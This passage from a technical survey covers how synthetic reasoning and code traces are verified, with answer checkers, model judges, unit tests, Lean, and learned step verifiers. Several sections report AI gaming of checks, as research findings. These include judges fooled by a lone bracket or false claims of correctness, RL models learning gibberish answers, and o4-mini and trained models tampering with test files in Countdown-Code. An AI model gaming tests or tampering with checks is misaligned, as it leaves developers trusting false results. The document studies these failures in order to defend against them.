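A language model can make the comparison instead of the rules. Given the question as well, it can handle cases where the right comparison depends on context. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the answer to the question is an angle, the reference is π/4, and the rules reject 45°. In another, the reference is the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the rules reject the equivalent expression n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

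A model judge can also accept wrong answers. The worst figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If these are percentages of all 500 items, the judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, so it was correct only about half the time. If they are percentages of the right and wrong answers separately, the judge is more accurate, but it still accepts a third of the wrong answers. In that case, on questions where 10% of the generator's answers are right, only 22% of the accepted traces would have the right answer.

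Other judges do much better. Huang and colleagues compared *generative* judges, which write some reasoning before the verdict, with *discriminative* judges, which give the verdict directly. They tested both kinds on responses that Math-Verify had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. In a separate test, they replaced the answers to 471 questions with text designed to fool a judge, such as a single bracket or an opening that claims the answer is correct. The last two columns give the share of these replacements that each judge accepted.

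| Judge | Precision | Recall | Lone symbols accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative, general-purpose) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (generative, general-purpose) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same 1.5B model after training as a judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier (generative, trained as a judge) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 22.1% |
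| xVerify-3B (discriminative, trained as a judge) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model as a judge made it more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges because they resisted nearly all the attacks. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, xVerify, which also differs from the other judges in its training data. Size matters too, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted only about 1% of the attacks even though it writes out its reasoning.

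These weaknesses became serious under reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues used their own trained judge as part of the reward, the model in training learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish. Its reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, but its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. With xVerify-3B as the judge, the two measures stayed within 0.004 of each other.

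A frozen generator cannot learn such tricks, so the attack figures overstate the risk for a single round of filtering. Some traces will still contain an empty box or break off mid-answer. A simple rule that rejects empty answers and stray symbols before the judge runs removes most of that risk.

### Asking a model only when the rules reject

A cascade combines the complementary strengths of rules and a model judge. It runs the rules first, accepts whatever passes, and sends only the rejected answers to the judge. The judge can only add to the traces that the rules accept, so recall is at least as high as with the rules alone.

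On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four maths datasets for rule-based verifiers, Math-Verify alone had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. Adding general-verifier in a cascade lowered precision to 0.980 and raised recall to 0.976. For every 1,000 right answers, the cascade accepts about 100 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones. A cascade also makes a weak judge usable, since the general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model found only 72% to 78% of the right answers on its own, fewer than the rules did, but raised recall to between 90% and 98% when combined with them.

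That trade-off gets worse on hard questions, where nearly all the answers the rules reject are wrong. Based on its precision and recall in the table, general-verifier accepts about 2% of the wrong answers it receives. This hardly matters when 17% of the answers it receives are right. But if only 2% are right and its error rates stay the same, slightly more than half of the answers it recovers will be wrong. Developers should therefore check recovered traces separately for questions with a low pass rate.

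It is less clear whether the cascade produces a better model, and all the scores and times below come from reinforcement learning. In the main maths experiment of Huang and colleagues, the cascade raised the average score over six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but increased training time by 25.7%. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge called TinyV for the same role, and report gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points with two different base models, for about 6% extra time. TinyV adds less time probably in part because it replies with a single word, while the judge in the first experiment writes out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of TinyV that reasons first, but found it too slow for practical use.

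The gains from TinyV depend heavily on one benchmark. Xu and colleagues averaged results over four benchmarks, including one they built from 250 questions whose answers are difficult to check. Without that benchmark, the gain falls from 2.6 to 0.2 points for the first base model and from 2.8 to 1.6 for the second. They also trained on questions chosen because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them, which favours the cascade.

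Cai and colleagues got a less favourable result when they used TinyV to recheck rejected answers. The average score was lower than with rules alone for three of four models, and 0.4 points higher for the fourth. Using a model judge for every answer was worse than rules alone for all four. This may be because their training questions mostly had simple answers, which left few false negatives to recover, but Huang and colleagues found a gain on the same dataset.

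For filtering, a cascade requires a single model call for each trace the rules reject, and it recovers some correct traces that the rules would discard. It is worth trying in general science, where the rules reject about half of the correct answers, but hardly worth the trouble for arithmetic questions with whole-number answers.

### What the references cost

Running the rules costs little because they need no graphics processors. The reference answers usually cost more. Maths datasets often include them, but in a new field somebody has to solve every question or write a program that does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, turns a written policy into code that computes the right decision in each case. Once the code exists, each reference costs almost nothing, but someone has to update the code when the policy changes. When a single rule was missing, the code gave the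 wrong decision in 10.1% of 124,416 possible cases.

A wrong reference is more harmful than a missing one. It makes the checker reject every correct trace and accept only traces that reach the same wrong answer, so precision on that question is zero even if the comparison is perfect. Such traces are more likely to turn up when the generator is sampled many times, or when another model wrote the references, because the generator may share that model's mistakes. Most pipelines would show the question as a hard one with a low pass rate.

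How often this happens varies between datasets. Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong references while validating their labels, but they weren't searching systematically. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers its checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because the reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. A useful way to find such cases is to look for questions where the generator's attempts largely agree on an answer that differs from the reference, then have a person solve a sample of them.

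Some questions have no short answer to compare, such as proofs, designs and requests for an explanation. Others have several correct answers, which Math-Verify can misjudge, according to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. The simplest solution is to leave such questions out, but this narrows what the student learns. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same base model on two sets of questions, with the same checker. On a benchmark of answers that are difficult to check, the model scored 53.0% after training on questions with simple answers and 58.6% after training on questions with more varied answers. Another option is to turn open questions into multiple choice, but guesses will often pass.

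The rules also need upkeep. Somebody has to adjust them whenever a new generator writes its answers differently or a prompt changes the marker that the extraction looks for. Software updates can also change verdicts. The Skywork team found that Math-Verify's behaviour changed between versions, and Xin had to pin the version of a parsing library because different versions gave different results.

### Right answers reached by invalid steps

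An answer checker can't detect invalid steps behind a right answer, and improving the references, the answer extraction or the equivalence test won't change that.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested whether different verifiers could rank a faithful explanation of a decision above an unfaithful one. A verifier that checks only the decision chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, about what chance would produce. This is almost inevitable, because such a verifier gives the same score to two explanations that reach the same decision.

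The more often bad traces reach the right answer by luck, the more accepted traces will have invalid steps. In the earlier multiple-choice example, bad traces are right 20% of the time. The table extends that example to other proportions of valid traces and adds a 2% chance of a lucky answer, which might suit a question whose answer is a small whole number.

| Traces with valid reasoning | Invalid share of accepted traces, 20% luck | Invalid share of accepted traces, 2% luck |
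|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 15% |
| 1% | 95% | 66% |

Invalid reasoning is therefore a minor problem for questions the generator can usually solve, but it can make up most of the accepted traces for questions it almost never solves, which are the ones developers sample most heavily. Real generators don't guess at random, so the true figures could be better or worse.

Direct measurements are scarce, and a striking one comes from models already trained with *reinforcement learning*. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only whether the model labels the examples correctly. One model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Training had rewarded that shortcut, so the figure probably overstates what a frozen generator would do. It still shows how often a model can pass a check on results without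 doing the reasoning that the developer wants to teach.

Some precautions take little effort. A developer can favor questions whose answers are hard to guess and ask for an exact expression instead of using multiple choice. The developer can also limit the number of traces from questions with a very low pass rate, and have someone who knows the subject read a sample of the accepted traces from those questions. Checking every step automatically requires a process verifier, which makes errors of its own.

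## Running tests and environments

When a task has no short answer to compare with a reference, a developer may be able to run the result instead. Most tests cover only part of the task, and some check for things that aren't in the task description, even though executable checks look more objective than comparing strings or using a model as a judge.

### What has to exist before a trace can run

The first requirement is a task description that mentions everything the tests check. The second requirement is a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without damaging anything outside it. The sandbox should use fixed versions of the operating system, the programming language and every package, because a change in any of them can change the verdict. The original SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model edits the code of an open-source project until a set of tests passes.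 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, among other faults, some of those tests could fail a correct fix because of the operating system or the Python version.

Each task also needs tests, or a description of the state the agent should leave the environment in. The expected outputs must come from a person who solved the task, a program the developer already trusts, or a model.

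The time limit matters more than it might seem. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, scored one set of generated programs under several limits. With 10 seconds per test, 44.2% of the programs passed. With 1 second, 40.1% passed, and with a tenth of a second, 30.6%. Cutting the limit from ten seconds to one would therefore discard about one passing program in eleven. (The programs came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but the effect of the limit doesn't depend on that.)

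Finally, the pipeline needs a rule for crashes. If the program itself crashes, it is fair to reject the trace. If the sandbox runs out of disk space or can't find a package, the trace may still be good, so the pipeline should run the program again.

### What a pass establishes

For code, a pass shows that the program gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs, in one environment, within the time limit. Suppose a wrong program fails on 5% of all possible inputs. Ten tests with random inputs will all miss the bug about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and it takes 59 tests to bring that below 5%. A single test of the right edge case would catch it, so the choice of inputs can matter more than their number.

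For an agent, the check usually inspects the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a folder or a database. A pass shows only that the inspected parts were right when the agent stopped. If the task is to delete temporary files and the script checks only that none remain, an agent that deletes the whole folder passes. The script also has to check that everything that should have stayed the same did. Even then, a pass doesn't show whether the agent took a sensible route. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 frontier models on tasks with scripted graders, in which models exploited a weakness in the grader at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

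Proof checkers such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules, so it checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original problem into it.

Translating a problem into Lean can introduce errors that are easy to overlook. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a problem about differences can become much easier or false. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and a two-line proof with no bearing on the original problem will pass. If the translated statement is false, every attempt to prove it fails, and the problem looks hard.

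Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks, 398 of them proven mechanically. The findings included empty statements of this kind, unprovable statements, and loopholes in the programs that run the checker. Having a model do the translation is cheaper but less reliable. One pipeline that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. A proof checker also reads only the formal proof, so if a trace contains several pages of prose before the proof, that prose goes into the training data unchecked.

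### Wrong programs that pass

Many widely used test suites have too few tests. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests eightyfold. They also report that the original tests of MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The larger suite had wrongly rejected the rest, so the original tests were better than the comparison suggests.

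Tests for larger software tasks have gaps too. An automated attacker searching for incorrect changes that would still pass found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the reviewed version of SWE-bench. With a single attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4%. These figures are the shares of tasks with such gaps. An ordinary generator isn't looking for the gaps, so it should produce a passing but incorrect change less often, although sampling it heavily on tasks it can't solve raises the chance.

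### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified also has the opposite problem, despite an expensive effort to prevent it. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. Whale Alert's news summary, *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), reports that 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests depended on specific function names that the task description never gave. In 18.8%, they checked for unrelated features.

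The audit looked only at problems a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. That is a high rate for tests that three experts had approved, and unreviewed tests are unlikely to be more reliable.

OpenAI had by then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tests also come from the history of real projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of this benchmark. A pipeline reviewed model attempts, task data and records of failures to flag likely flaws.

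A rise like that makes broken tests more important. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. Those tasks account for 13% of the failures when models pass 23.3% of tasks, and 51% when models pass 80.3%. Similarly, when a developer switches to a better generator in a filtering pipeline, a larger share of the rejected traces are good ones. Reading a sample of rejections is then a quick way to find broken tests. It won't find tests that are too lenient, because the programs they wrongly accept aren't among the rejections.

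Tests written by a model can be worse. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model wrote extra tests to close the gaps in software tasks, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The fullest human review of model-written tests comes from Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They used the model DeepSeek-V3 to write coding problems, solutions and tests, then had junior and senior programmers examine the tests for 300 Python samples, of which 200 had passed the model's tests and 100 had failed. The reviewers judged only 21% of the test suites both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, which lets wrong programs through. The juniors then wrote their own tests, and 49% of the samples that had failed the model's tests passed theirs. Some of those samples may contain bugs the juniors missed, but the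 juniors' tests agreed well with the seniors' (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Kappa between the model's tests and the experts' tests was just 0.07. If the finding that 49% of rejected samples passed the experts' tests applies to the model-written tests used in that comparison, this kappa implies that only about 57% of accepted samples passed the experts' tests. A filter with rates that close barely separates good samples from bad. These were the simplest model-written tests in the study, and better ones improved the trained model more.

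### Repairing a test suite

Chambon and colleagues show how to strengthen tests without rejecting too many correct programs. They built their dataset for reinforcement learning, but their method of repairing tests would work equally well for a filter. They started with DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of 12,275 competitive programming problems with human submissions labelled correct or incorrect. The original tests were poor. An earlier study they cite found that only 67.1% of the tests generated by mutation were valid inputs, and that the tests for over 4,000 problems rejected nearly every correct submission.

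A model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The expected outputs came from running human solutions already known to pass the original tests, not from the model. A batch of 15 new tests was kept only if at least two human solutions gave identical outputs on all of them. The model had ten attempts at writing a generator for each problem, so a problem could gain up to 150 tests.

In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received new tests. The average share of incorrect submissions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems where this share exceeded 5% fell from 81 to 27. The average share of supposedly correct submissions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

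With these averages, the earlier formula shows precision rising from 57% to 83% on hard problems where 10% of programs are right, but a tenth of the good programs would be rejected. Most developers would accept that tradeoff. The calculation uses human mistakes as a stand-in for a model's. It also counts every newly rejected "correct" submission as a loss, although some had real bugs that the original tests had missed.

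The average isn't enough to judge the new tests because their quality varied between problems. On one problem, they eliminated all the false positives, which had been 32.9% of incorrect submissions, and rejected only three programs labeled correct, all of which had bugs. On another, they again eliminated the false positives, but only 11.8% of correct submissions still passed because the inputs were so large that the rest ran out of time. On a third, an input broke the rules stated in the problem.

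Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the tests. They dropped a new test if more than 20% of the correct submissions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output. They capped the share of tests that could be dropped for each problem. They then dropped any problem that had lost more than a quarter of its correct submissions or still passed more than 5% of the incorrect ones. This stage reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. The method needs trusted solutions for every problem, which programming contests provide and most other sources don't.

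### How many tests, and how strict

Better tests are worth the effort only if they lead to a better trained model. Gureja and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. In most comparisons, they trained it on 70,000 synthetic samples chosen by the filter being tested, 70,000 fixed samples of public contest code, and a small amount of other text. They repeated each run with three seeds and averaged scores over six benchmarks. Because half of the code samples were fixed, the results may understate the filter's effect.

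The first experiment varied *test quality*. In the minimal version, the model that wrote the tests saw only the problem. In the structured version, it also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and had to cover edge cases those tests missed. In the contrastive version, it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of the solutions would fail. Structured tests raised the trained model's score by 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point. The total gain over the untrained base model was 7 points, so improving the tests contributed more than half of it.

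Next they varied the number of tests from one to four, keeping the same test writer and prompt and requiring a solution to pass every test. Going from one test to two raised the average score by about 3 points, but the score fell when they used more than two. Another model's difficulty ratings showed that each additional test removed a larger share of the hard problems.

Faulty tests alone can produce this pattern. Suppose each test rejects 10% of correct solutions on easy problems, 30% of correct solutions on hard problems, and half of all wrong solutions, and that its errors are independent of the other tests' errors.

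| Tests a solution must pass | Correct solutions kept, easy problems | Correct solutions kept, hard problems | Wrong solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 4 | 66% | 24% | 6% |

The second test removes a quarter of all wrong solutions. The third and fourth together remove another 19%, but they halve the number of correct solutions kept for hard problems. Precision keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only precision would keep adding tests.

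To measure the effect of problem difficulty, Gureja and colleagues built two training sets in which solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. One set contained 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other contained 20% hard and 40% easy. The model trained on the set with more hard problems scored 6 points higher, twice the gain from the second test. This further supports the explanation that best fit the earlier experiments, which is that a filter can do harm by removing hard questions.

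They also varied the *pass threshold*, the share of tests a solution must pass, from 10% to 100%. For most programming languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results. Whether a lower threshold helped depended on the tests. On LBPP, a benchmark of difficult problems, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% reduced the score by half a point with minimal tests but raised it by a point with structured ones.

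In the example above, allowing one failure in four tests raises the share of correct solutions kept on hard problems from 24% to 65%, but it also raises the share of wrong solutions kept from 6% to 31%. If each test caught 80% of wrong solutions instead of half, the same rule would keep only 3% of them. Allowing a failure therefore makes sense only when the individual tests are strong.

By the earlier rule of thumb, three seeds are enough to detect a 3-point difference if the standard deviation between seeds is at most about 1.3 points, and a 1-point difference if it is at most about 0.4. The gains from the second test and from structured tests are therefore reasonably credible, but the effects of the threshold on LBPP, where a point is about six problems, are only suggestive. The results of having three models write the tests instead of one are also only suggestive, since scores rose by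 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java but fell by 1 in Python.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, the failing solutions belonged to harder questions than the passing ones. Gureja and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 41,000 problems for which they had both a good and a bad solution. The good solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the bad ones 5%. Training on the good solutions gave a score 3 points higher, so correctness does help when the questions are the same. However, this contrast is extreme. A program that fails 95% of its tests may not run at all, while a real filter mostly has to separate good programs from nearly good ones.

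### Tests, a model judge and random selection

Results from a much larger dataset are less encouraging for model-written tests. For *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter coding model write solutions to 5 million questions, along with ten tests for each, and then score every solution from 1 to 5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500,000 samples chosen in four different ways.

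| Samples chosen | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed every test | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Passed every test | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
| Top score from the judge | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

Selecting samples that passed every test worked barely better than selecting at random. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the advantage is one problem at most. In the OpenThoughts experiment, filtering with tests written by GPT-4o-mini gave no advantage. The judge's selection did better, by three or four problems on the two versions of HumanEval, but both versions use the same problems, so the two results aren't independent.

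Most solutions passed either all of their tests or none. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the full passes partly to the model's bias towards its own work, since a model that misreads a question may write a solution and tests that share the mistake. They attribute the complete failures to faulty tests and to programs that can't run in practice, for example because they time out. If faulty tests are common, the filter throws out good solutions along with their questions. Ahmad and colleagues think the gain was small because the filter chose between different questions instead of choosing the best solution to each one, which made the data more correct but less varied.

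Gureja and colleagues also tried model judges, but in their setup GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked one solution per problem. Training on the judges' choices worked about as well as training on solutions that had passed structured tests, and better than training on solutions that had passed minimal tests. Each judge's choices overlapped with those of the structured tests by only about a third. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer who has only a simple prompt for writing tests may do better to have a model read the code.

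### Cheating that survives the filter

The errors so far involve real attempts to solve the task. A generator can also pass a check by tampering with it, and then the filter keeps a demonstration of how to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying this. The model has to reach a target number using each of the given numbers exactly once. It writes its solution in a file that also states the puzzle's numbers, and it can change anything in that file or in the test file. The *proxy* criterion is that the test passes, and the *true* criterion is that the model's solution is correct for the original puzzle. Because the task is arithmetic, the true criterion is easy to check, which is rare in real software work.

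Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 traces that met the proxy criterion, as an ordinary pipeline would. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by altering the test or the problem. The acceptance rate was over 97% and precision was nearly 99%, so neither figure would have worried a developer.

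The consequences appeared during reinforcement learning, with the proxy criterion as the main reward. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models this way without fine-tuning them on the traces. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the filtered traces and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six started with a cheating rate close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began cheating within about 100 steps. At their peak, they cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts, while their ability to solve the puzzle honestly collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. These results don't support a statement by Khalifa and colleagues that all the models learned to exploit the test.

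Because the cheating rate started low, evaluating the filter by testing the model on the same puzzles right after fine-tuning would have shown almost no cheating. The habit became visible only when later training rewarded it, using the same check that had let the bad traces through. A developer who plans only supervised fine-tuning runs less risk than one who will follow it with reinforcement learning on the same tests.

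Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 traces each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were dishonest. All three models started cheating earlier in reinforcement learning when more of the traces were dishonest, and two also had a lower final cheating rate with the 5% set. In the larger models, 1.2% had been enough to lead to cheating, so there is no obvious safe level.

Cheating also carried over to other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted HumanEval problems with some of the tests visible, and a model judge looked for solutions written only to satisfy those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the judge flagged 3% before any training and 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

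*Filtering on the true criterion* prevented the problem. Khalifa and colleagues removed every dishonest trace, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. The two training sets differed by fewer than 200 traces, so their size can't explain the result. They tested this only on the model most prone to cheating.

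Few real tasks have such a simple true criterion, but detecting tampering doesn't require one. Every form of cheating in this environment changed a file that the model should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after would have caught it. A pipeline can also store the tests where the agent can't write to them, and run them from a clean copy once the agent has finished. These precautions stop tampering, but they don't stop solutions that pass only because the tests cover too little.

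### What the machinery costs

*Writing tests* is usually the largest expense. SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 individual expert reviews to produce 500 tasks, many of which turned out to be flawed. Model-written tests cost very little each, but making them reliable requires having trusted solutions and being willing to discard problems. Chambon and colleagues kept 2,723 of their original 12,275 problems.

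Tests run mostly on ordinary processors. Running every solution in *OpenCodeInstruct* on its ten tests takes about 50 million test executions, which a developer can spread over many machines. In the reinforcement learning runs of Chambon and colleagues, adding larger tests increased total training time by about 25%. A filter needs to run the tests only once for each batch of traces. Agent environments need more compute per trace because each attempt requires its own copy of the system, often with a database or web server running inside it.

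*Unstable results* make a correct program more likely to fail as the test suite grows. If each test has a 0.1% chance of failing regardless of the program, a correct program will fail at least one of 150 tests 14% of the time. Rerunning the programs that fail reduces this to about 2%, provided the causes are random. Chambon and colleagues found such instability by accident, when the pass rate of correct submissions in their sample rose on two problems after they added tests. Adding tests can't raise the pass rate if results are stable, and they attributed the rise to timeouts that varied between runs. Running programs on the same machines as model training makes this variation worse, because the two compete for processor time.

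Tests can break even if nobody edits them, because their dependencies change. A package disappears from its download site, a new release changes a default, or a website that an agent visits gets a new layout. Saving a complete image of the sandbox prevents most of these problems for code, but not for tasks that need the live internet. Regularly rerunning a known correct solution for each task is a good way to detect changes. If the solution passed last month and fails today, the environment has changed, and any traces rejected since it last passed need to be rerun.

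Known loopholes can be surprisingly cheap to close. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders in a set of agent tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. In another project, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. Errors also tend to be concentrated in a small number of test suites. In a study of MBPP's tests, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs, so a developer with little time should start with the tasks where sampling audits find the most wrong programs passing.

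## Learned verifiers for outcomes and for steps

Once trained, a learned verifier needs only the question and the trace, so it can help when a question has no reference answer and no tests to run. It can also help when there is a reference answer but the developer wants to know whether the steps behind the trace's answer are valid. Its accuracy depends on the labels it learned from, and developers can't read its rules as they can read a comparison script or a unit test.

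### Training on right and wrong answers

An outcome verifier learns from complete solutions labelled right or wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each of thousands of maths problems, labelled them by automatically checking the final answers, and trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the label. The verifier's prediction at the end of a solution is used as that solution's score.

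A learned verifier needs reference answers only for its training. A developer who has references for 10,000 questions and none for another 90,000 can train the verifier on the first group and use it to filter traces for the second.

The verifier also learns the answer checker's mistakes, such as right answers labelled wrong because of their format and lucky answers labelled right. To test how much the lucky answers matter, Lightman and colleagues trained small outcome verifiers on identical solutions with two sets of labels, one from checking the final answers and one from their best process verifier. The process verifier's labels produced a noticeably better outcome verifier. The researchers attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which final-answer checking labels as correct.

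### Step labels from people

A process verifier needs a label for every step. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that are valid but misleading or unhelpful. They used labels only up to the first mistake. This takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a person judging it without a reference also has to look for a mistake.

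PRM800K contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the verifier. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the verifier missed, so labelling it is more informative than labelling an obvious failure. In a simulation with a model in place of the human labellers, labelling solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as much data as this strategy.

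Lightman and colleagues then used both kinds of verifier to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The process verifier did better at every number of candidates tested, and it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The two verifiers had different training sets, so this wasn't a fair comparison. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of verifier were trained on the same solutions, although the labels came from the large process verifier instead of people. Neither experiment used the verifiers to choose training data.

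Human labels take a lot of work and still contain errors. If each one takes a minute, 800,000 labels take about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

### Step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with *rollouts*. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and an answer checker compares each final answer with the reference. If a_j is the answer from continuation j, a\* is the reference and N is the number of continuations, a step can receive either of two labels:

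soft label = (1/N) · Σ 1(a_j = a\*)

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j = a\*, otherwise 0

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* used the hard label because it allowed ordinary language model training, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

A step can have potential and still be wrong. Suppose the question is 17 × 6. The first step splits it into 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6, and the second incorrectly states that these are 60 and 48, when 7 × 6 is 42. Six of eight continuations recheck the multiplication and finish with 102, and the other two add 60 and 48 to get 108. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

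Hard labels are especially likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If each continuation has a 20% chance of repairing the step, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 83%. The same calculation applies to multiple-choice questions with five options, where a continuation can guess the right answer.

Correct steps on hard questions can be mislabeled as wrong. If the model can finish the solution from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a label of 0. The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step. A stronger model reaches the right answer more often from both correct and wrong steps, so it mislabels fewer of the correct ones and more of the wrong ones.

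No person has to read the solutions, but generating the continuations takes a lot of computation. *Math-Shepherd* covers about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. With six steps per solution and eight continuations per step, that would take about 21 million continuations. Every problem also needs a reference answer.

### Step labels from models and solvers

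A language model can also judge each step directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process verifier for models that search documents to answer questions, using step labels written by QwQ-32B. The researchers labelled 50 traces themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. A frontier model also audited the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning.

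*PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage adds anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of that audit, so they had little effect on its overall result, but they would make up nearly all the steps in a dataset of mathematical or scientific reasoning traces.

Solvers can supply more objective labels for problems in formal logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate inference and checks it with Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. The method works only if the steps can be written in a form Z3 can check.

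*Fin-PRM* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources of labels to train a process verifier for finance. DeepSeek-R1 generated 3,000 traces on multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark with expert explanations. Each step received three scores between 0 and 1: the share of eight rollouts that reached the right answer, a model's rating of the step's quality, and an accuracy score that combines a model's judgements of the step's logic and facts.

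The formula for combining the scores gives the highest one the most weight, so a bad step can get a positive label. If all eight continuations repair a wrong step, its rollout score is 1. Even if its other two scores are 0, the combined score is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. This is above the 0.5 threshold, so the verifier trains on the step as a good one. A plain average would be 0.33, and the step would get a negative label.

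### Fewer labels, longer verdicts

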